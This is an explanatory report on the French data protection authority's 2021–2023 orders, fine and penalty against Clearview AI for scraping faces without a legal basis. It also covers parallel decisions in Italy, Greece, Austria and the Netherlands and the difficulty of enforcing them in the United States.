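# The CNIL's sanctions against Clearview AI over facial recognition

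## How Clearview's search engine works, and how the French case began

In November 2021 France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), ordered the American company Clearview AI to stop collecting and using photographs of people in France without a lawful ground. It fined the company €20 million in October 2022 and charged it another €5.2 million in April 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. Clearview has no office in the European Union, so the case tests how far the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, can reach a foreign company that builds its product partly from pictures of Europeans.

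Clearview, founded in 2017, sells a search engine for faces. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger, such as a still from a security camera, and get back other photographs that seem to show the same person, with links to the web pages they came from. More than 3,000 American police departments use it, according to *Quelques photos sur internet suffisent à créer un gabarit biométrique* (Barbey, 2022), an article for a Swiss privacy law site.

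### From a web page to a search result

Two official accounts describe how Clearview's search engine works. The CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) draws on complaints, public sources and information from other European regulators. The UK Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) gives a more detailed account. It reproduces the findings of fact that a tribunal made after Clearview's general counsel gave evidence in November 2022, during the company's appeal against a UK fine.

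The process starts with scraping, the automated copying of images and other data from web pages. Clearview runs a general crawler that goes from site to site, and it also gets images from contractors, whose crawlers each target a single website. The crawlers copy what a visitor can see without logging in, including social network profiles, staff pages, blogs, press articles and frames from YouTube videos. Clearview's own crawler obeys robots.txt files, in which website owners ask crawlers to keep out, but the contractors' crawlers ignore them. The CNIL found no filter for pictures of children. According to the CNIL, Clearview blocks a few hundred addresses of adult sites, while Clearview's general counsel says it blocks tens of thousands of adult websites.

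A face detector then checks each picture for faces. Since 2022 Clearview has discarded pictures without a face; before that it kept them, but computed nothing from them and left them out of searches. The remaining pictures go to cloud storage run by an outside provider, and the information collected with them goes into a separate database. That information always includes the address of the source page, and can include the caption, the name and description on a social media profile, the camera model, and the date and time of the shot. It rarely includes location coordinates, since most social networks remove them when a user uploads a picture. Clearview's chief executive estimated in June 2020 that 10% of the images had coordinates, but a search of 3 billion images in January 2022 lowered the estimate to 2%.

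Clearview makes these photographs searchable by using a machine-learning algorithm to compute a biometric template, a set of numbers, from each face. The British findings call these numbers vectors. They work like coordinates, so two pictures of the same face should give points that are closer together than those from pictures of different people. The English translation of the CNIL's decision uses the word "hash", which may mislead a technical reader, because a tiny change in the input of an ordinary hash scrambles the output and would make it impossible to search for near matches. Clearview stores similar templates near one another, a step it calls indexing, so that the system can quickly find the templates closest to that of a new face. The tribunal found that this grouping does not sort people by family or ethnicity.

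When a client uploads a photograph, the system computes a template from it in the same way and compares it with the stored ones. The client sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a green circle for a very close likeness or an amber one for a weaker likeness. The client has to judge whether two pictures show the same person, as the results include no percentage and no confirmation that they do. If no stored face is similar enough, the search returns nothing rather than the nearest face. Clearview keeps the uploaded picture with the date and time of the search, and the client can set an alert for when the crawlers later copy a match.

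The software scored above 99% for accuracy in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the person in the photograph, a thumbnail's source link matters at least as much as the match, because one click on it can lead from an unknown face to a name, an employer or a circle of friends. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool to automate this step, going from a match to possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts.

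The database grew throughout the French proceedings. It held more than 3 billion images in May 2021, according to Meyer's *European privacy activists launch international assault on Clearview AI's facial recognition service* (2021). The CNIL reported more than 10 billion when it published its order that December, and more than 20 billion in October 2022. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database* reported more than 40 billion in November 2023. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *reported ice contracts with clearview ai for facial recognition technology* records a September 2025 US immigration enforcement contract that refers to more than 50 billion. Around the end of that year, the law firm Ashfords cited more than 60 billion in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR*.

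These numbers seem to come mostly from the company itself, and they are not fully consistent. The British tribunal received an estimate of 75 million new images a day, or about 27 billion a year. But according to Biometric Update, the total took 20 months to grow from 20 to 40 billion, which is about 33 million a day.

### What the GDPR asks of such a company

The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. A photograph qualifies if somebody could recognise the face in it, even if its subject has posted it publicly. Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural traits and make it possible to single that person out. The template that Clearview computes from a photograph is therefore biometric data as well as personal data, and the CNIL treats it as separate from the photograph.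 Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the controller and is responsible for that processing. The CNIL held that Clearview is the controller of its database. A controller must have one of the six legal bases in Article 6: consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not override. Article 15 gives people the right to obtain their data from the controller, along with an explanation of what it does with them. Article 17 entitles people to have their data erased in certain cases, including when the processing is unlawful. Article 12 requires the controller to make these rights easy to use.

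The CNIL's chair can open an investigation and issue a formal notice (*mise en demeure*), an order to comply by a deadline. The restricted committee decides on fines, and five members sat in the Clearview case. Before the committee meets, the chair appoints one of the CNIL's commissioners as rapporteur to investigate and write a report, to which the company may respond. The rapporteur then presents the case to the committee but is not a member of it, so the person who brings a case does not decide it.

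### The complaints of 2020 and 2021

Between May and December 2020, the CNIL received complaints about Clearview from people who had difficulty accessing or erasing their data. One complainant had a third party write to the company to request her data, and the explanations due under Article 15, in electronic form. Clearview acknowledged the request and referred her to an online platform. After more than two months and three further e-mails, it asked for a photograph and an identity document, and referred her to the platform again. After more correspondence about the identity document, the third party sent a formal letter of demand, four months after the first request. The CNIL counted seven letters before Clearview agreed to respond.

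Even then, Clearview sent her only the images its search had found and the information attached to them. Article 15 also requires details such as the purpose of the processing, the recipients of the data and how long the company will keep them, but for these Clearview sent her a link to its privacy policy.

Clearview had some reason to check who was asking, because stalkers could use access requests to search for other people if it sent pictures to anyone who submitted a face. Article 12 lets a controller ask for more proof of identity where it has reasonable doubts. But this complainant had already supplied a photograph and identifying details. The CNIL concluded that demanding a document as well, together with the delay, obstructed a right that the company had a duty to facilitate.

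The CNIL does not name her, but she is probably Zoé Vilain, an executive at the maker of a privacy app, which announced a closely similar complaint for her in July 2020. Jumbo Privacy (2020) described four months of work, nine e-mail exchanges and a final formal letter; a press release from Jumbo Privacy (2020) mentions the refusal to send a picture of an identity document. Clearview eventually replied with a PDF containing three photographs, one of which showed an unrelated person. Three photographs are too few to judge the system's general error rate, but the mistake shows why someone might want access, since a search for her face had turned up a stranger's photograph and whatever its source page contains.

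Clearview's privacy policy further narrowed the right of access by allowing only two requests a year and covering only data collected in the twelve months before the request. The CNIL found no basis for this. The policy set no retention period, and the file contained no indication that Clearview deleted images after a year. Under the policy, a person who made a request in 2021 would not be told about a picture collected in 2018, even though a police client might still find it.

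A request for erasure got no answer. The complainant could not have solved the problem by taking her pictures off the web either, because Clearview keeps the copies it has already made, as Barbey points out.

The CNIL's chair ordered an investigation in August 2020, and on 27 October the authority sent Clearview a questionnaire about its processing, its current and former users in France and the rest of the EU, and some of the complaints. Clearview replied on 27 November but answered only a small part of the questionnaire, and it gave no answer on the legal basis for its processing. Other European authorities helped supply the missing information under Article 61 of the GDPR, which provides for mutual assistance between regulators.

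A company with its main establishment in one EU country deals chiefly with that country's regulator. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so each authority could act only for its own territory, and campaigners filed complaints in several countries at once. On 27 May 2021 the London group Privacy International complained to the French and British authorities, while the Hermes Center did so in Italy, Homo Digitalis in Greece and noyb in Austria. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* sets out the arguments, which rested on people's access requests and on technical and legal analysis. The groups contended that Clearview had neither consent nor a legitimate interest. They also argued that Clearview could not rely on the exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", because posting a portrait does not publish the facial template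 made from it.

Clearview answered that it had never had a contract with an EU customer and that the access requests had turned up only publicly available information. The first claim did not rule out use without a contract, and Meyer noted that Sweden's privacy regulator had found earlier that year that the Swedish police had used the app unlawfully. The second claim, even if true, did not show that Clearview had complied with the GDPR, which also covers public personal data.

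### The formal notice of 26 November 2021

Six months after Privacy International's complaint, the CNIL's chair, Marie-Laure Denis, issued the formal notice. In it, she alleged that Clearview processed personal data without a legal basis, contrary to Article 6, and failed to respect the rights of access and erasure under Articles 12, 15 and 17. She did not cite Article 9, although Privacy International had relied on it and the CNIL itself described the templates as sensitive. The CNIL may have thought Article 9 unnecessary, because processing any kind of personal data without a legal basis under Article 6 is unlawful.

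Clearview had two months to stop collecting and using the data of people on French territory without a legal basis. According to Barbey's summary of the notice, the company also had to delete the data it held, make it easier for people to access their data and respond to the requests for erasure.

Compliance would have taken some engineering, because Clearview could not easily pick out the people in France. A face does not show where a person lives, and only about 2% of the images had coordinates. Partial filtering was possible, however. After a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, a few months after the French deadline, the company blocked photographs with Illinois coordinates from searches. It also decided not to compute templates from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or on websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs. A similar filter for France would have caught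 some pictures and missed others, such as a Parisian's portrait on an American conference page.

Publishing the notice required a separate decision, which the CNIL's executive committee took on 6 December. The CNIL's *Decision of the Executive Committee* (2021) gives four reasons. Several million people in France had their faces on public web pages and so were likely to be in the database. The pictures and their sources could reveal tastes, political opinions or religious beliefs. The breach of Article 6 was very serious, and most of the people concerned had no idea that the software might affect them. The last reason is slightly at odds with another part of the decision, under which the published text would stop naming Clearview after two years.

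The committee also stated that the notice was not a sanction. It carried no fine, and the restricted committee had played no part in it. If Clearview had complied in time, the CNIL would have closed the proceedings and announced the closure.

When the CNIL made the notice public on 16 December, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company "does not have a place of business in France or the EU", had no customers there and did nothing that would bring it under the GDPR (Rosemain, 2021, *France rebukes U.S. AI company for privacy breaches*). But Clearview did not reply to the notice itself, or to the reminders of 3 March and 4 April 2022. On 2 June the chair appointed a rapporteur, Claude Castelluccia, and the case moved towards the restricted committee.

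## The €20 million fine of 2022 and the €5.2 million penalty of 2023

The rapporteur's report reached Clearview on 14 July 2022, and the company sent no written reply. In September somebody signed for a letter summoning it to the restricted committee's session of 13 October, but nobody came to represent it. On 17 October the committee adopted decision SAN-2022-019, which fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop its unlawful processing. For each alleged breach, the CNIL recorded that the company had offered no defence. The committee therefore never had to answer the objections that a lawyer for Clearview could have raised to parts of its reasoning.

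### Why the GDPR applied

The GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU, or if its processing is related to monitoring their behaviour there (Article 3(2)). The committee relied only on the monitoring ground, Article 3(2)(b).

The committee began by establishing that Clearview held data about people in the EU. Clearview's privacy policy listed photographs, the information extracted from them and information derived from faces. Clearview collects this data from the whole web, including global social networks, so the committee inferred that people in France were in the database. The inference is hard to dispute with more than 20 billion images, although the committee did not count people or take a sample. Clearview had also already sent one complainant the results of a search for her face.

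Monitoring was harder to show, because the word suggests following somebody over time, and a Clearview client may search for a face only once. Under Recital 24, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the test is whether people are tracked on the internet, including whether they may later be profiled. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour or location. The committee also cited 2019 guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. According to the board, a company can be monitoring people in the EU without intending to target them. It added that not all online collection or analysis of personal data is monitoring, and that regulators must consider why the controller collects the data and what behavioural analysis follows.

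The committee first argued that a Clearview search result is a behavioural profile. A photograph and its source page can reveal a person's habits or preferences. A link to a social network will probably identify the person's account, a press article may describe what they did, and coordinates can show where they were. The committee added that posting a photograph is itself behaviour, because the person chooses how much of their life to expose. It also reasoned that EU residents do most of these things in the EU.

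The committee concluded from this that Clearview's processing was linked to monitoring. Clearview keeps updating its database, so a client can repeat a search and compare the results to see how a profile changes. The committee also held that even a single search counts, since it gives access to someone's profile at any time.

The committee's reasoning is weakest on the word "evaluate" in the definition of profiling. Clearview's software evaluates how alike two faces are, and the police officer who opens the links evaluates the person. The committee considered it enough that the result "makes it possible to assess" a person's interests or behaviour. By that standard, an ordinary search engine would also profile anyone whose name a user typed in, a comparison the committee did not discuss. It had a partial answer in Article 3(2)(b), which covers processing merely "related to" monitoring. It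 also treated the scraping, the database and the search as one operation meant to sell a means of identifying people. British courts later considered who does the monitoring, in proceedings where Clearview, unlike in France, argued its side.

The argument from repeated searches is more convincing, and the committee could have strengthened it by mentioning that clients can set an alert for new pictures of a face. Such an alert is much closer to monitoring in the everyday sense than comparing two searches by hand.

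Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so no authority could take the lead under Article 56, and the committee based the CNIL's power to act in France on Article 55. The CNIL therefore did not have to agree its decision with other regulators, and several countries could each fine Clearview for the same database.

### Why Clearview had no legal basis

Clearview had not told the CNIL which legal basis it relied on, and its privacy policy named none, so the committee itself considered each of the six in Article 6. It ruled out consent because Clearview had not obtained any. It then said in one sentence that contract, legal obligation, vital interests and public task did not apply to this kind of processing.

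Clearview has no contract with the people in the pictures, no law requires it to collect the pictures, and collecting them is not necessary to save anyone's life. Public task is less obvious as a legal basis, because police forces perform one when they identify a suspect. But the committee had already found that Clearview itself processes the data solely for commercial purposes, whoever uses the search engine.

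The only remaining possible legal basis was legitimate interests. The committee was willing to assume that Clearview's economic interest could qualify. It decided the matter by weighing that interest against the rights of the people concerned, without separately examining whether the processing was necessary for that interest, which Article 6 also requires.

The committee gave little weight to the fact that the pictures were publicly available. It held that public data remain personal data, and that the law contains no general permission to reuse them. It cited a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, which said that publication may count in a controller's favour if the data were published with a reasonable expectation of further use, for example in research. The committee weighed Clearview's commercial interest against the intrusiveness of the processing. The company gathers many photographs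 of one person, attaches information that can reveal their private life, and computes a template that can identify them. The committee considered a third party's mere possession of such a template a significant breach of privacy, and Clearview held templates for an extremely large number of people.

The committee then asked what people could reasonably expect when Clearview copied their pictures. These people had no relationship with the company, and most did not know that its software existed, which was not open to the public. Someone who posts a portrait may expect strangers to look at it from time to time, but the committee did not accept that they should also expect it to be used in facial recognition software.

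The argument that people were unaware of Clearview weakens as the company becomes better known, and the CNIL published its decision partly to tell people about the software. The distinction between looking at a portrait and computing a template from it does not depend on publicity in the same way. The committee considered mainly people who had posted their own photographs or agreed to their publication. It could also have considered people who appear in a friend's group photograph and never had a choice. It also did not weigh children's interests, although Article 6 gives them particular weight and the CNIL had found that Clearview did not filter out their pictures.

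Clearview's best counter-argument would probably have been based on its clients' interests. Article 6 allows for the interests of third parties, and the company describes its product as a tool for identifying the perpetrators and victims of crimes. Finding an abused child is a much weightier interest than selling subscriptions, but the committee mainly considered Clearview's commercial and financial interests. The argument might still have failed, because Clearview would have had to show that police work required a permanent biometric database of millions of people in France, almost none of whom were suspects. And since it denied having French customers, it would have had to rely on the needs of police forces abroad.

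### The other breaches

Most of the remaining findings concerned how Clearview had handled the complainants' requests. The committee found that the company had breached Articles 12 and 15 by obstructing access to personal data and giving an incomplete answer. Because the committee had already found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the data, the company's failure to answer a request for erasure was enough to establish a breach of Article 17.

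The committee also held that Clearview breached Article 31, the duty to cooperate with the regulator, by answering the questionnaire only in part and not responding to the formal notice. The notice had not cited that article. The finding depends on the one about jurisdiction, because a company not subject to the GDPR would have no duty under Article 31.

The committee called the templates sensitive data under Article 9 only when explaining the size of the fine, and it found no separate breach of that article. It therefore did not rule on Privacy International's argument about the exception for data "manifestly made public". Finding a breach of Article 9 would not have raised the maximum fine, which is the same as for Article 6.

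### How the committee arrived at €20 million

The GDPR caps fines for breaches of Articles 6, 12, 15 and 17 at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €20 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less.

Clearview did not disclose its turnover. The CNIL instead cited press reports that valued the company at €130 million at the beginning of 2021. A company with that valuation is very unlikely to have an annual turnover of more than €500 million, so the fine was almost certainly the highest that the committee could impose.

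The €20 million fine was large for Clearview, at about 15% of its reported valuation. The company had raised almost $40 million from investors since 2017, according to SecurityWeek's *France Punishes Clearview AI For Failing To Pay Fine* (2023), so the fine equaled roughly half of all the money it had raised.

A fine under the GDPR must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The committee justified the amount by the scale of the processing, the severity of the breaches, the biometric nature of the data and Clearview's evident unwillingness to cooperate. It did not divide the €20 million among the breaches, and after citing the valuation it did not discuss how much Clearview could afford. Clearview could have argued for a lower fine if it had submitted its accounts.

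### The injunction and the daily penalty

The committee added an injunction because Clearview could in principle have paid the fine and carried on. The injunction ordered Clearview not to collect or process the personal data of people located in France without legal grounds for the facial recognition software it sells. Clearview also had to delete all the personal data of these people, in particular those of the complainant who had requested erasure. It first had to respond to the access requests it had already received, because deleting the data would have left nothing to show the people who had asked for them.

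In the legally binding French text, the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2022-019 du 17 octobre 2022* (2022), the injunction covers processing "sans base légale" (without a legal basis). Read literally, it does not ban Clearview's software in France, and the company could process the face of somebody who had consented. But the committee had rejected every legal basis for the existing database, and Clearview cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for consent, so in practice the injunction is close to a ban on the existing product.

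Clearview had two months from notification to comply and send the committee proof. After that, it would owe a periodic penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. This too was the legal maximum under French law, and at that rate 200 days of delay would cost as much as the fine. The committee reasoned that, to work as a threat, the penalty had to suit both the gravity of the breaches and the company's means, and that the unlawful processing contributed indirectly to Clearview's profits.

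Clearview could also challenge the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, within four months of notification.

### Clearview's answer in the press

Clearview responded to journalists rather than to the committee. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*, Hoan Ton-That repeated to the news agency AFP that the company had no clients or presence in France and was not subject to the GDPR. He added that there was "no way to determine if a person has French citizenship" from a public photograph alone.

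Clearview's lack of premises in the EU does not exempt it from the GDPR, because Article 3(2) was written for companies without an establishment there. Its lack of clients would matter if the CNIL had accused it of offering services to people in France, but monitoring their behaviour does not require a French customer. An American police officer, for example, can use the software to look up someone in Lyon. Clearview's 2021 argument that its results contained only public information fails because processing public personal data also requires a legal basis.

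The GDPR protects people who are in the EU, whatever their citizenship. The injunction therefore covers an American living in Lyon but not a French citizen living in Montreal. Ton-That was right that a face does not reveal nationality, but the company did not need to know anyone's nationality to comply.

Clearview would still have had difficulty carrying out the order, because a face does not show where a person is and the committee did not explain how to identify everyone in France. A filter like the one for Illinois would have missed many people. To be certain of complying, Clearview might have had to delete far more than the data of people in France, perhaps the whole database. A French order would then have determined what American police could search. Clearview could have raised this objection with the committee or the Conseil d'État.

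However, this difficulty does not excuse all of Clearview's failures. The company could have answered the few people who had written to it about their data without knowing where millions of people were. It could also have replied to the CNIL and proposed a partial filter without first sorting its database.

### The penalty of April 2023

Clearview sent the committee no proof of compliance within the two months. On 13 April 2023 the committee concluded that the company had not complied with the injunction and imposed a €5.2 million penalty, which the CNIL announced on 10 May. The CNIL's announcement, reproduced in the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), contains no finding from a new inspection of the database. Because Clearview had to prove that it had complied, the lack of proof was enough to establish non-compliance.

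The €5.2 million penalty equals 52 days at €100,000 a day, but the CNIL's announcement did not explain which days it had counted. The CNIL had published its 2022 decision on 20 October. If Clearview received it that day, the two-month deadline expired around 20 December, 114 days before the committee met on 13 April 2023, and the committee charged for less than half of the delay. The decision may instead have taken longer to reach the United States. Notification on 20 December would have moved the deadline to 20 February, exactly 52 days before the meeting.

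The €5.2 million periodic penalty was attached to the injunction, not to the €20 million fine. Some news reports confused the two, including an AFP story in SecurityWeek whose headline said France had punished Clearview for failing to pay its fine. *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (Lomas, 2023) reports that a CNIL spokesperson confirmed the fine was unpaid but attributed the new penalty to the company's continued failure to comply. Clearview would still have owed the penalty if it had paid the fine and kept its database unchanged, but not if it had deleted the data and proved it in time, even with the fine unpaid.

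The CNIL's public list of sanctions (CNIL, 2026), which identifies companies only by their activity, also describes the breach as a failure to respond to the injunction. The April 2026 version dates the €5.2 million charge to 17 April 2023, four days after the date given in the CNIL's announcement. The charge is the largest of its kind on the list since 2020. The next largest is €65,000, and many are for a few thousand euros, owed by doctors, lawyers and small companies.

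The list contains no second charge against a developer of facial recognition software. Three more years of penalties at €100,000 a day would have totaled about €110 million, more than five times the original fine.

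## Other EU regulators, and the difficulty of enforcing their decisions

Italy fined Clearview €20 million eight months before France did. Greece imposed the same amount in July 2022, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024. Austria found Clearview's data processing unlawful in 2023 but did not fine the company. All four authorities found breaches of Article 9, on biometric data, and of Article 27, which requires a foreign company subject to the GDPR to appoint a representative in the EU, whereas the CNIL found no breach of either article.

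### Italy and Greece

The Italian authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after individuals complained that Clearview was collecting data about them, including biometric and location data, without a legal basis. Clearview did defend itself there, arguing that it was conducting tests to support a rollout, according to Biometric Update's *Italian privacy authority fines Clearview AI €20M, orders biometrics deletion*. Even if that were true, it would not have given Clearview a legal basis for holding pictures of people in Italy.

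The Garante's decision of 10 February 2022 cites more articles than any of the others. Enforcement Tracker, an online database of GDPR fines, lists Articles 5, 6, 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 27. The breaches of Article 5 included using data for a purpose other than the original one and keeping it longer than necessary. According to the EDPB's summary, the Garante banned further processing of the data of people in Italy and ordered Clearview to erase the data it held, answer any pending requests from individuals and appoint an EU representative.

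The Greek case began with an access request from Marina Zacharopoulou, a member of Homo Digitalis. In May 2021 the group complained that Clearview had not properly answered it, and asked the authority to examine the company's practices as a whole. The EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* lists breaches of Articles 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 and 27. Homo Digitalis (2022) adds that the authority banned Clearview from collecting and processing the data of people in Greece using facial recognition, and told it to delete the data it already had. Greek authorities said that Clearview never responded at any stage, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia.

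### Austria and the Netherlands

In Austria, noyb had complained on behalf of one person. Clearview filed submissions in December 2021 and April 2022, according to noyb's case log. The authority held that no exception to Article 9 applied. It added that, for any data outside Article 9, Clearview could have relied only on legitimate interests, and that the complainant's privacy clearly outweighed the company's "purely commercial interests". The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* lists Articles 5, 6, 9 and 27. The authority ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative, but did not ban it from processing anyone else's data.

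noyb appealed because it wanted a ban. The Federal Administrative Court paused the case while the EU's Court of Justice considered what regulators must do once they find a breach. On 31 January 2025 it ruled for noyb and told the authority to decide again on the ban. The log's last entry, from that February, records noyb's reply to the authority's questions.

The Dutch decision is dated 16 May 2024, but the authority announced it only in September. Clearview had ignored two access requests from people in the Netherlands. The authority also found that Clearview had no legal basis for its processing, processed biometric data unlawfully, failed to inform people, made it difficult for them to access their data and had no EU representative. It issued four orders to end the breaches, backed by penalties of up to €5.1 million. The fine is well above the €20 million cap that the CNIL had applied.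 The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* calls it a "total amount", so the authority presumably added up fines for separate breaches.

The Dutch reasoning was also stricter than the French in other ways. The CNIL had been willing to assume that Clearview's economic interest could be legitimate, but according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch authority held that the company's business interests did not qualify. It also gave weight to the presence of minors in the database, which the CNIL had noticed but not weighed. It treated the breaches as deliberate because Clearview had carried on after other EU authorities sanctioned it, so the earlier fines had some legal use even though they were unpaid.

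The Paypers reported that Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful, unenforceable and lacking due process. But Clearview did not file an objection, so it lost the right to appeal. It also said that it served only agencies outside the EU. According to Fortune (2024), the Dutch regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, replied, "That's bad enough".

| Country and date | Fine | Article 9: biometric data | Article 14: informing people | Article 27: EU representative | Main orders |
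|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | Breach | Breach | Breach | Stop, erase, appoint a representative |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Breach | Breach | Breach | Stop, erase |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | No finding | No finding | No finding | Stop processing without a legal basis, erase |
| Austria, May 2023 | None | Breach | No finding | Breach | Erase one person's data, appoint a representative |
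| Netherlands, May 2024 | €30.5 million | Breach | Breach | Breach | End the breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

### What the French decision left out

The omission of Article 9 matters most. Under Article 6, Clearview could have argued that catching criminals outweighs the privacy of people in its database. That argument would not be enough under Article 9, because its exceptions do not include legitimate interests. If a court had accepted the argument under Article 6, the central French finding would have been overturned, but the other four decisions would still have had Article 9 as a legal basis.

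The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" was Clearview's most obvious way around Article 9. FLIB's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*, a commentary that considers the Dutch decision somewhat hastily reasoned, quotes EDPB guidance from April 2023 on the exception. The guidance concerns police use of facial recognition, but it supports what Privacy International and its allies had argued in 2021, that posting a portrait does not make the biometric template derived from it public.

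Article 14 requires a company that obtains personal data from another source to inform the person concerned. When the CNIL weighed the interests involved, it counted people's unawareness of Clearview against the company, but it did not treat the failure to inform them as a separate breach. Clearview might have replied that it could not practically contact millions of strangers, since Article 14 makes an exception for disproportionate effort. Even under that exception, a company must protect people's interests by other means, such as making the information public.

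A representative under Article 27 would have given regulators and complainants an address in the EU, but no assets to seize. A company that ignores an order to delete data can just as easily ignore an order to appoint a representative.

Two cases from 2021 had narrower aims. In Hamburg, the regulator dealt with one person's right to erasure and imposed no fine, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. Clearview told the regulator that it had deleted certain data, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the GDPR does not apply to it. Removing one person is much easier than removing everyone in a country, because the complainant can supply a photograph to search with. In Sweden, the regulator fined the police for using Clearview. The fine left Clearview's database unchanged, but the police, unlike Clearview, could hardly deny that Swedish law applied to them.

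### What Clearview owes and what it has paid

The French, Italian, Greek and Dutch fines add up to €90.5 million. The French penalty of 2023 brings the total to €95.7 million, and the Dutch penalties, if charged in full, would bring it to €100.8 million. These totals are consistent with the "nearly 100 million euros" in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) and the "roughly 100 million" given by noyb. Vlačihová gives a higher figure, €107 million, alongside a table that also includes the British fine.

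Officials in three of the four countries have spoken about non-payment. In May 2023, the CNIL confirmed to Lomas that Clearview had not paid. In April 2025, the Italian commissioner Guido Scorza was still looking for a way to collect his authority's fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. The Greek authority told Solomon that it could not begin registering and collecting its fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe.

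The claim that Clearview has not paid "a single euro" anywhere comes from Solomon's investigation. For the Netherlands, the claim depends on the journalists' word, because the Dutch authority declined their interview requests and refused to release its correspondence with the company. noyb's statement that Clearview is "simply ignoring" EU authorities is slightly overstated, because noyb's own log lists two submissions by Clearview in Austria.

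There is less evidence about deletion. The CNIL inferred non-compliance from the lack of proof, and Solomon wrote only that Clearview appeared not to have deleted European data. In February 2025, the Austrian authority was still asking whether Clearview had erased one Austrian complainant's data, 21 months after ordering it to do so. The best evidence comes from Hoan Ton-That. Solomon quotes him as claiming, at the end of his remark about French citizenship, that it is "impossible to delete data from French residents". That makes it very unlikely that the company has carried out the French order.

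### What collecting in the United States would take

A regulator first has to deliver its decision to the company. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. A consular document of September 2024, more than two years after the fine, records that "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried through its New York consulate and got no reply. Italy's state lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm, and Scorza asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to help notify the company. Delivery may be less of a problem for France, since somebody signed for the CNIL's summons in 2022.

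The next step, enforcement, is harder because Clearview seems to have no bank accounts or customer payments in the EU for the authorities to seize. In the United States, they would need a court order, which Scorza hopes an American judge will issue once Clearview has been notified.

The law offers little support for enforcing these fines in the United States. According to Solomon's summary, a 2021 study for the EDPB warned that many countries, including the United States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties as binding. States usually enforce one another's public-law penalties only under a treaty, and none covers these fines. New York's statute on foreign money judgments also excludes fines and other penalties. A European court's award of damages to an individual might be easier to enforce, because it compensates someone instead of punishing the company, but the people in the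 pictures would have to sue for it themselves.

The CNIL has also been in contact with the FTC about ways to make Clearview pay, according to CPO Magazine's *Overdue Data Protection Fine for Clearview AI Facial Recognition Software*. The FTC could investigate Clearview for breaking American law, but that would not make the French fine enforceable in the United States. The FTC would also have to be willing to act. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement is one of Clearview's main clients, and Solomon describes the Trump administration as protective of American technology companies facing foreign sanctions.

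Even if a court ruled in the regulators' favour, they might not recover much. CPO Magazine cited estimates that Clearview's turnover was $1 million to $5 million a year in 2023. Even at the upper end, the EU penalties would equal about twenty years of revenue.

Even when a regulator can enforce a fine against a company, payment may be slow. Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, has levied about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm Irish fines before they become payable, so much of that money may still arrive. Clearview, however, never challenged the EU decisions, according to noyb, so no appeal is holding up payment of its fines.

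### Directors, users, prosecutors and the AI Act

The Dutch authority is investigating whether it can hold Clearview's directors personally liable. According to CPO Magazine, that would depend on whether they knew of the breaches and chose not to stop them. Their knowledge should not be hard to show after so many decisions, some of which the company commented on in the press. Unlike Clearview, its directors also have a reason to visit Europe. But as long as they and their assets stay in the United States, a Dutch fine against them would be as hard to collect as one against the company.

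Regulators can avoid this obstacle by warning Clearview's users. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reports that the Dutch authority told organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview is illegal. Dutch police forces and retailers are based in the country, have money to pay a fine and answer to a regulator, and the Swedish fine shows that users can be penalised. Such warnings can close the European market to Clearview, but they don't stop American police from searching for the faces of people in France or the Netherlands.

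On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers under section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties of this kind to administrative fines. Section 63 covers the misuse of personal data with intent to make an unlawful profit or to cause harm, so prosecutors would have to prove more than a regulator does. But noyb argues that they could use the full range of criminal procedure, including measures that work across the EU, and that managers could face prison, "in particular if traveling to Europe".

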